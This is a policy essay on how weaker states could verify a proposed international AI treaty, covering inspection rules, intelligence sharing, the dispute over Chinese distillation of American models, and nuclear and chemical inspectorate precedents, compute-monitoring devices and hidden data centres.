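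This account of what Washington and Beijing would demand is persuasive, but it does not explain why other parties should get so much less. Having a reason to monitor compliance also does little for a state that lacks the means to do it.

Any party could request a challenge inspection of a suspect site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But approval requires consensus, so the United States could block an inspection of an American site or an ally's, and China could do the same. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The MIRI Council would also decide by consensus whether a party had violated the treaty, so it could not rule against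 the United States or China without that country's agreement.

The rule on unfiltered data could make states less willing to share intelligence. Suppose South Korea learned about a hidden Chinese data centre from an agent inside a Chinese company, and told the CTB. Read literally, Article X would oblige the CTB to give China the tip. The article also requires the CTB to protect state secrets and the identities of whistleblowers, but does not establish which duty comes first. A careful intelligence service would give its tip to the United States instead, leaving the CTB and the weaker parties with even less evidence. The two powers would also learn which of their own sites the CTB suspected. They would be entitled to the kind of material that Iran obtained despite the IAEA's secrecy, when it got hold of some of the agency's planned questions.

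Developers in other countries would bear a commercial cost. A French or Indian company planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to let CTB staff examine all its code and data. It would then need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse. The CTB would share information about the run with both governments, whose companies might compete with the developer.

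Daley warns that even narrow compliance data can reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments or the reliability of a country's computing. He wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, and to let the inspected party check that they do. He calls this "filterability" and admits that nobody has shown it would work against a hostile state. Even if the technology worked, Article X would not allow the CTB to filter what it gave the two powers.

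The draft would also legally let Washington and Beijing relax the rules for each other. They could amend the treaty by agreement between themselves, while other parties could only recommend changes. Militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, so the draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other states might find this unfair.

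Weaker parties might have to accept the use of force on evidence they had not seen. Under Article XII, a party with "credible evidence" could sabotage or bomb a suspected superintelligence project as a last resort. The other parties would agree not to retaliate. The attacker would have to publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, but not the evidence. The Council would review the attack, though the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

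In return, other parties could keep using AI chips under supervision, and Council members would pay the CTB's whole regular budget. The Council could also invite some parties to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but it would choose which parties to invite and what to show them.

### Would the treaty protect hacking?

The draft counts "cyber" as NTM, but its scope is unclear. The definition ends with "other remote-sensing capabilities", which could suggest that cyber includes observing networks from outside but not breaking into a laboratory's servers. The protection also depends on whether hacking for intelligence is consistent with international law, and lawyers disagree about that.

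No general treaty bans peacetime espionage. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by a group of international lawyers, concluded that cyber espionage does not in itself break international law, although the method used may. The group disagreed on whether remote spying becomes unlawful if its effects are severe enough. Other lawyers argue that a state that copies files from a server in another country violates that country's sovereignty, wherever the hacker is, because it is exercising government power on that country's territory. They point out that the country's own police would often need a court order to get the same files.

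Governments are divided too. In 2018 Britain said it saw no specific rule of sovereignty restricting cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention in another state's affairs. France said in 2019 that a foreign state could violate French sovereignty by penetrating French computer systems.

As written, the draft does not clearly protect breaking into computers. Supporters could reasonably argue that states which sign a treaty naming cyber as a means of verification have consented to some hacking. The draft's reference to international law weakens that argument, because the draft does not expressly authorise anything otherwise unlawful. A state that found foreign hackers in its systems could expel them and deny that the hacking was lawful NTM.

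Clear protection for hacking to check compliance would create other problems. The Interim Agreement of 1972 let each side keep its existing construction practices even if they hid something from satellites. Article X bans deliberate concealment but has no such exemption for ordinary computer security. A laboratory that encrypts its training logs to keep out thieves also keeps out foreign governments checking compliance, and its own government and a foreign one could disagree about which purpose was deliberate. A treaty could exempt normal security measures, but those measures would then block much of the hacking the treaty was supposed to protect.

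Protecting cyber intelligence gathering would mostly disadvantage a state with weak cyber intelligence. It would have to tolerate intrusions that it could not match, much as a country without satellites would have gained nothing from the 1972 clauses protecting satellite monitoring. It would also have trouble telling whether an intruder was looking for treaty violations or stealing a model.

### The distillation accusation

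A dispute over distillation is a current test of what a third state can check, although it involves no AI treaty. Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competing models.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies' joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026), they had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through millions of requests, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies listed American models the companies had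 allegedly used, skills they had allegedly copied and rough dates. They also said the companies avoided detection by, for example, sending requests through proxies known as "transfer stations". ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) noted that the advisory gave more detail than earlier American accusations.

A third state could check some of these details against public release dates, and not all of them match. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had drawn on 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before the earliest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025. Another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out at the end of September 2025, after the stated period. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, or they may have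 been careless with dates. DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list and were available early enough. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which anyone can download from OpenAI, so the company did not have to evade any controls to use it.

Chinese documents provide better evidence that distillation took place. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to build 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. In an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, Reuters found that Chinese military researchers had also trained systems on output from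 OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

Any government with people who read Chinese could repeat this work without help from American intelligence, but doing so would not confirm the alleged scale. If each of the 10,750 examples ran to 1,000 tokens, the set would total about 11 million tokens, roughly 1 per cent of a billion. Government papers encouraged distillation, but AsiaOne reported that they did not instruct companies to distil American models. A third state would need account records from American AI companies to check who sent millions of requests and through which proxies, and it has no right to demand those records.

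China rejected the accusation the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports but urged Washington to refrain from unfounded accusations, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as common practice and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported that the ministry also accused the United States of a double standard. In July, the ministry had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

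Calling a practice normal does not deny that it happened. A US official told Reuters that, in private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but had made no firm commitments. The two governments therefore seem to disagree partly about what should be forbidden, and better intelligence would not settle that disagreement.

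Both rivals looked for wrongdoing by the other and publicised it, as Baker and colleagues would expect. But both stood to gain from their accusations. The charge of distillation supports the American case for tighter controls on chip exports, and the counter-charge supports China's claim that everybody does it. Even people close to the subject disagree about how much distillation matters. The US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. A third state can be confident that Chinese developers distilled American models, but its view of the alleged scale would depend largely on its trust in the American agencies and companies.

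### What chip makers and host states can bargain with

Some states with modest intelligence services control things the United States and China would need for an agreement. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan's TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and two or three companies, mainly South Korean, dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips require. These companies' records of how much they made and who bought it are evidence about both American and Chinese buyers that does not come from either country's intelligence services.

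These states could refuse to cooperate unless they received a seat on the Executive Council or the same data as its founders. The MIRI draft already allows for adding states with "specific leverage over AI development". They would have the most bargaining power before they signed, because the two powers could not reliably track new chips without them. Most other states would have little to bargain with, and the parties would not normally sell AI chips to any that stayed out.

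Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have less leverage than their market shares suggest. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and the Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure, so China might doubt that their records were independent of Washington. China also claims Taiwan as its territory and would hardly accept it as an equal on the Council. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it does for nuclear safeguards, but Taiwan would then have obligations and no vote. Factory records also do not show how buyers use their chips, and China makes a growing number of its own.

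Countries that host data centres also have leverage, because they can openly obtain evidence that a foreign intelligence service would have to steal. Daley notes that a real agreement would need the cooperation of states that host chips and cloud services. If an American company trained a forbidden model in Malaysia, the Malaysian government could find out without American help and show others the evidence. The proxies and cloud services in the distillation case also leave records wherever they operate, so a host government could check part of the American accusation itself.

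This evidence covers only a host's own territory. Malaysian officials could inspect every data centre in Malaysia and still know nothing about a secret run in Nevada or Inner Mongolia. A government that has worked hard to attract an American or Chinese company's investment may also prefer not to look closely at what the company does in its territory.

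## Can an international inspectorate make the evidence more equal?

A host government's records cover only its own territory. To learn what happens in Nevada or Inner Mongolia, a weaker state needs either an ally or an inspectorate. An inspectorate can make the evidence more equal in four respects: who collects it, who interprets it, who sees the results, and who decides what to do. Equality in one doesn't guarantee equality in the others. Even if every government receives the same file, some may lack the analysts to understand it or a vote on how to respond.

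Existing inspectorates differ widely in these respects, as the table shows. The last row is a French proposal that other governments never adopted.

| Body | Who collects | Who interprets | Who sees the results | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban organisation | Its own sensors, and members' national technical means | Its analysts, then each member | All members, including raw data | 30 of 51 council members must approve an inspection |
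| IAEA | Its inspectors, commercial satellites, and members' tips | Its staff | Members see reports, and staff keep the files | The Board, by majority |
| Chemical weapons organisation | Its inspectors, sent to a site that the accuser names | Its inspectors | All members receive the final report | Three-quarters of the council can stop a challenge inspection |
| Satellite agency (proposed 1978) | Governments' satellites at first, later its own | Its staff | Members | Never settled |

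### The test-ban network

Evidence collection is most equal under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. A commission in Vienna is building the treaty's network of 337 facilities, including seismometers, underwater microphones and stations that sample the air for radioactive particles. About 90 per cent of the network was working by 2023. Every member has access to all the data, raw or processed. In 2018 the commission had 278 staff and a budget of $128 million, while the United States was spending about $81 billion a year on intelligence.

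North Korea exploded its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Twenty-two of the network's seismic stations recorded the explosion, and within two hours members had a first estimate of its time, place and magnitude. Two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon. A government with no satellites or spies could examine all this evidence.

Members are less equal in their ability to interpret the evidence. The commission's analysts publish lists of events, but the treaty leaves each member to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. The commission offers members training and free software, which helps countries with few seismologists but doesn't give them the expertise of an American weapons laboratory.

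The treaty also lets states use evidence from national technical means, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for the corresponding article of the MIRI draft. During the negotiations, the United States insisted that members could use their own intelligence to request an inspection, while China feared that this would legitimize spying. The compromise allows such intelligence if a state obtained it in accordance with international law, and requires 30 of the 51 council members to approve each inspection. A state with better sensors can therefore request more inspections, but it has to persuade many other governments to approve them.

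No such inspection has taken place, because the treaty is not in force. By July 2026, 179 states had ratified it, but nine of the states that must ratify it had not, including the United States, China and Russia.

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. Robert Floyd, who heads the commission, replied that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded two tiny tremors 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak for analysts to identify the cause. The network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Other governments could therefore use the shared data to rule out a large test, but they had no evidence of a small one beyond the American claim.

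### Leads and open sources at the IAEA

The IAEA still relies on governments for many of its leads on hidden sites, but it also searches public sources itself. Twice a day, a database called the Open Source Information System gathers news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts about nuclear activity (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Each analyst spends between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries for an assigned group of countries.

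Krawec thinks independent researchers could soon build a public version for AI without any government's permission. It would help a small foreign ministry more than a large intelligence agency, which presumably already has something similar. But it would inevitably cover open countries better than closed ones, and a government hiding a data centre would try to keep it out of the news.

The IAEA's record since it gained wider powers is encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure by safeguards that include the Additional Protocol, whereas the older safeguards had repeatedly missed undeclared plants. However, few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under the stronger system, and a violation that nobody discovered would not be counted as a failure.

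### Chemical challenge inspections

Challenge inspections could in principle reduce the advantage of states with good intelligence. Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can request one, so a small state with one good informant has the same right as the United States.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate for the Chemical Weapons Convention, reports in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no state requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention came into force, and July 2025. Members instead asked the OPCW for missions arranged case by case, in countries including Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and Britain.

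No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the United States has publicly accused Russia, Iran and Syria of breaking it. In April 2018 a Syrian government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma and killed about 43 people. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called this option "uncharted territory". An accuser has to reveal some of what it knows, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused will claim that they have cleared it. The accused can also retaliate by requesting inspections of the accuser's own sites.

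The missions to Syria produced important evidence but did not find everything. Syria joined the convention in 2013. In May 2026, well over a year after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, inspectors supported by the new authorities found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

The procedure would also need changes to suit AI. The convention requires at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and the host can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, or five days in all. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a run banned by the MIRI draft in 28 hours. The convention also lets the host log off its computers to protect secrets, which at a data centre would hide most of what the inspectors came to see.

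Practical arrangements are incomplete too. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to name an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, but the OPCW reported that 51 of its 193 members had still not done so at the end of May 2025. An AI inspectorate that had to act within a day would need such arrangements in place from the start.

### France's proposal for a satellite agency

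In May 1978 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing asked the United Nations to create an International Satellite Monitoring Agency. Only the superpowers then had reconnaissance satellites good enough to check arms treaties, and Giscard wanted other states to have such evidence too. A UN group of experts reported in 1981 that the agency was feasible and could grow in three stages. It would first analyse pictures that governments supplied, then receive data from their satellites at its own ground stations, and finally launch satellites of its own.

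The proposal failed mainly because the two states with the satellites did not want it. The Soviet Union held that verification was a matter for the parties to each treaty, and the United States cited political, technical and financial difficulties. Both would have given up an advantage, and the first two stages depended on their images. France and its supporters could have started with the third stage, but that was the most expensive.

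Allies have succeeded in sharing satellite analysis on a smaller scale. In the early 1990s the Western European Union, a defence organisation, opened a centre in Spain to analyse satellite images for its members. The centre now belongs to the European Union and uses commercial and government images.

The superpowers refused to share satellites but later accepted the test-ban network. One likely reason is that a seismometer records explosions and earthquakes but reveals little else, whereas a satellite that can photograph a missile silo can also photograph an air base. States will probably accept shared monitoring more readily if the instrument can reveal little beyond the violation.

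### A rival or a third party as verifier?

An AI agreement could have the United States and China inspect each other or give the work to a third party. Baker and colleagues describe a trade-off. A Chinese laboratory might trust international inspectors to act in good faith but would suspect American ones of stealing its models or tampering with its equipment. However, a third party would take longer to set up, might be less effective, and would lack the major states' intelligence. Governments could share some of their intelligence, but they would then face the disclosure dilemma. Baker and colleagues also suggest a mixed arrangement, such as a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to interview staff.

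Their comparison considers how much the inspected state trusts the verifier and how effective the verifier is. For other states, who receives the findings matters at least as much. China might find an American office with Swiss interviewers more acceptable, but the office would still report to the US government. Inspections between two powers can satisfy both and leave other states with little more than published totals, as those under New START did.

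International control doesn't guarantee neutrality either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that could grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes. The network's members were the United States, several of its allies, Singapore and the European Union, but not China. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. The threat to withhold chips would be credible because many steps in making them each depend on one to three companies, whereas each nuclear item under comparable export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. But the exporting states would have great influence over all the others, and an agency that grew out of this network would have trouble persuading China that it was impartial.

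### What monitoring devices could show

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues led from the University of Oxford, argues that intelligence operations can reveal important facts about a rival's data centres but probably cannot provide reliable, continuous access to the details of every computation. Most verification would therefore require the inspected state's cooperation.

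One proposed method would let a laboratory prove its compliance without handing over its secrets. Both sides would first inspect the hardware in a declared data centre and fit devices to the network connections between machines. As data passed, each device would produce "cryptographic commitments", which are short strings of characters calculated from blocks of data. Nobody can work back from a string to the data, or in practice find different data that produce the same string. The laboratory would keep the data, and the inspectors would receive only the strings.

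The laboratory would later load the data into a separate data centre, preferably in a neutral country, that both sides had inspected and guarded together. Computers there would recalculate the strings. If these matched the originals, the laboratory had supplied the same data that the devices had recorded. The inspectors' programs could then check, for example, how many FLOP a training run had used. Both sides would see the result, and the computers would delete the data. Some AI chips already have security features that could produce the strings without new network devices.

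If the method worked, evidence about forbidden runs in declared data centres would no longer depend on the few states that excel at hacking. An inspectorate could give test results to Kenya as easily as to the United States, and nobody would have to decide whether a stolen training log was genuine.

But matching strings show only that the laboratory has not altered what the devices recorded. The devices may not have recorded everything, so inspectors would also have to look for unmonitored cables and chips. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that both sides inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously.

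Devices outside the chips have limited precision too. Baker and colleagues think these devices suit rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing doesn't matter. Even a small amount could break the MIRI limit, because a forbidden run could occupy as little as 1 per cent of a large centre's chips. Baker and colleagues also calculate that a single network tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the devices would have to process data on arrival or record only random samples.

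Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They also acknowledge that a neutral data centre faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that, in the meantime, physical inspection can often substitute for technology that is not yet available. That is probably true, but an inspector walking through a data centre is likely to see more secrets than a narrow-purpose device would record.

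Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution should run the system, though they say institutions are most useful when three or more states are involved. The choice would matter greatly to weaker states, because in a system run by two powers, each would write its own secret tests and only those two would be sure of seeing the results. An inspectorate could employ its own specialists to write tests and report the results to all members.

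### Why hidden sites remain a problem

No monitoring device can report on a data centre that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, but think the other two tasks can remain feasible even if the limits become stricter. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and an inspectorate could cut the power to a monitored site as a last resort.

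Good production records would make that search easier. If an inspectorate tracked every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, it would need to find only the chips made before the agreement began. Perhaps a million of those would still have no known owner.

Hidden chips could also become more useful as algorithms improved. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, then after four years 1,000 hidden chips could do what takes 81,000 today (1,000 × 3⁴). Some would have broken by then, but probably not enough to cancel the gain.

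Inspectors could not visit every possible site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, which they calculate is roughly the power needed for 100 H100s. The IAEA makes about 3,000 inspections and other visits a year. A cluster could also be inside a factory or hospital that isn't on any list of data centres.

One of Harack and colleagues' proposals could even make hidden sites harder to identify. Armed forces may refuse to reveal where they keep their AI chips, so inspectors would check a data centre built into a shipping container, seal it and let the owner move it to a secret place. Devices inside would keep reporting on what the chips did. This might persuade armed forces to accept monitoring, but a government that photographed an unexplained container of computers could no longer tell from its location whether inspectors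 already knew about it.

An inspectorate would therefore still need leads from national intelligence. It could reduce this dependence by taking reports directly from employees. Baker and colleagues recommend that staff at monitored companies regularly meet inspectors in person, so that an employer cannot easily isolate someone who wants to report a violation. But these meetings would require the host government's consent, and a secret government project would not offer them.

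### When compliance data is also intelligence

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because a state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a later war. As Daley summarises their argument, this problem is most severe when states cannot check compliance from outside and inspectors have to enter places where forbidden and permitted work happen together. A large data centre fits this description well, since the same chips may serve a commercial chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day.

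Harack and colleagues give an example from Iraq. Saddam Hussein continued to obstruct UN inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security services protected him, and that foreign governments would use the information to attack him. Later reports that the United States had eavesdropped through the inspectors' equipment showed that his fear was reasonable.

Daley applies the argument to AI. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, inspectors might ask how many chips a laboratory has, how it connects them, and how heavily it uses them. The answers would also show how quickly the country could assemble computing power for a war and where the bottlenecks were. A state that feared revealing this would restrict the data, which would make other states less certain that it was complying. Their governments, or domestic opponents of the agreement, would demand more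 access, and the fear of spying would grow.

Yes-or-no answers that each seem harmless can together reveal a lot if inspectors can keep asking questions. Suppose a laboratory says only that a run used between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but an inspector can use a monitoring system to check whether the run exceeded any chosen figure. Each well-chosen question halves the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. After seven questions, the range has shrunk from two powers of ten to 2 / 2⁷, or about 0.016 of a power of ten, so the inspector knows the size of the run to within about 4 per cent.

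Filterability, in Daley's sense, is the separation of compliance evidence from other secrets. To achieve it, a jointly governed technical secretariat would receive only specified records, and rules would limit how long it kept them. Before the system started, experts would publish what each device could reveal beyond compliance. They would also test how much information leaked when someone repeated a question or combined the answers with other data. In the example above, the system would report only whether the run exceeded the treaty's threshold.

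Recent research has measured and reduced such leaks, but only in six limited verification tasks. Daley also points out that no rule of the secretariat can stop an intelligence agency from combining what it learns there with satellite images, job advertisements and intercepts. The commitments that Harack and colleagues propose are one way to achieve filterability. Harack and colleagues are more confident than Daley that the engineering will succeed, but Daley's caution seems better founded until someone has built such a system and let capable attackers try to break it.

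His last point also limits how much sharing can help weaker states. Suppose every member receives the same monthly figure for a laboratory's chip use. Kenya learns only the figure, but the United States can compare it with electricity data and intercepted messages, and may work out when the laboratory will finish its next model. Equal access to detailed data could therefore give weak states better evidence of compliance and still increase the strong states' lead in intelligence, though narrow results carry less of this risk.

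### What would fairer rules cost?

An inspectorate could require corroboration before it acted against a state. Suppose that a strong state's accusation against a rival has a 40 per cent chance of being right, as in the earlier invented example. Inspectors then look for a second, independent sign, which they find in 60 per cent of real violations and 10 per cent of false alarms. If they find it, the chance that the accusation is right rises to (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 80 per cent. But they miss it in 40 per cent of real violations, and a forbidden training run may finish before the search does. The inspectorate could sensibly ask questions and send inspectors after one plausible tip, but require corroboration before finding a violation. Reports from two allied agencies would not count as corroboration if they repeated the same source.

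Using several suppliers of intelligence would reduce the effect of selective reporting. With one supplier in the earlier example, an inspectorate detected 68 per cent of violations by the supplier's rivals and 24 per cent of those by its allies. If a second, equally capable supplier had the opposite friends and enemies, the chance of detection would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.95), or about 70 per cent, for both groups. A violator that both suppliers want to please would still escape detection 72 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95). If the second supplier made mistakes as often as the first, the inspectorate would also have twice as many false tips about honest rivals to investigate. Nor can an inspectorate make anyone contribute. The IAEA already accepts information from all its members, and the imbalance remains. An inspectorate would have more control over commercial suppliers, and could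 buy images from companies in several countries so that no single government could cut it off.

Disclosing evidence to the accused protects honest states from forgeries and mistakes. But it also gives a guilty state time to clean up, and it may expose the source, so suppliers would share less. To make a cleanup harder, an inspectorate could delay disclosure until its staff had copied logs or sealed equipment. To protect sources, it could borrow an idea from British courts, which in some national-security cases appoint a security-cleared lawyer to challenge secret evidence on behalf of someone who may not see it. The lawyer generally cannot discuss the evidence with that person afterwards and so may miss an innocent explanation that only the accused would know, but this is still better than having nobody challenge the evidence. For technical disputes, Daley suggests a similar arrangement in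 which a panel trusted by both sides examines secret methods and publishes its conclusions with a range of uncertainty.

Equal access to results should be easier to achieve than equal access to data. An inspectorate could tell all members at the same time which sites it had checked, what it had tested for, how large a violation the test could have missed, and what it found. This would be a large improvement on the MIRI draft's Article X, which guarantees unfiltered information only to the United States and China. Members would still have to trust the inspectorate's staff, because they could not repeat the analysis as seismologists can with the test-ban network's data. Those two countries might refuse to join because they would lose their privileged access.

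An inspectorate also needs an independent budget for analysis, or it will depend on its richest members to explain the evidence to it. If an AI inspectorate divided its costs as the IAEA does, the United States would pay about a quarter. Capping any one state's share at 10 per cent would raise the other members' combined share from about 75 per cent to 90, so each would pay about a fifth more. In return, they would get some protection against a large contributor influencing what the inspectorate is able to do. In 2001, for example, the United States stopped paying for the test-ban commission's work on inspections while continuing to support its sensors.

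Keeping good analysts would be hard even with enough money. The OPCW normally limits inspectors to seven years' service, and its 2025 update describes the resulting loss of skills. In November 2024 its member states agreed to let it rehire former inspectors. An AI inspectorate would also have to compete with companies that pay far more than any international organisation. Borrowing specialists from governments or laboratories instead would save money but bring back the suspicion that UNSCOM's borrowed inspectors attracted.

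Even with all these rules, the inspectorate's members would have to decide what to do about a violation. They could adopt the chemical weapons model, in which neither the accuser nor the accused votes on whether an inspection goes ahead. That would prevent the United States or China from blocking an inspection of its own data centres, so either might refuse to sign.
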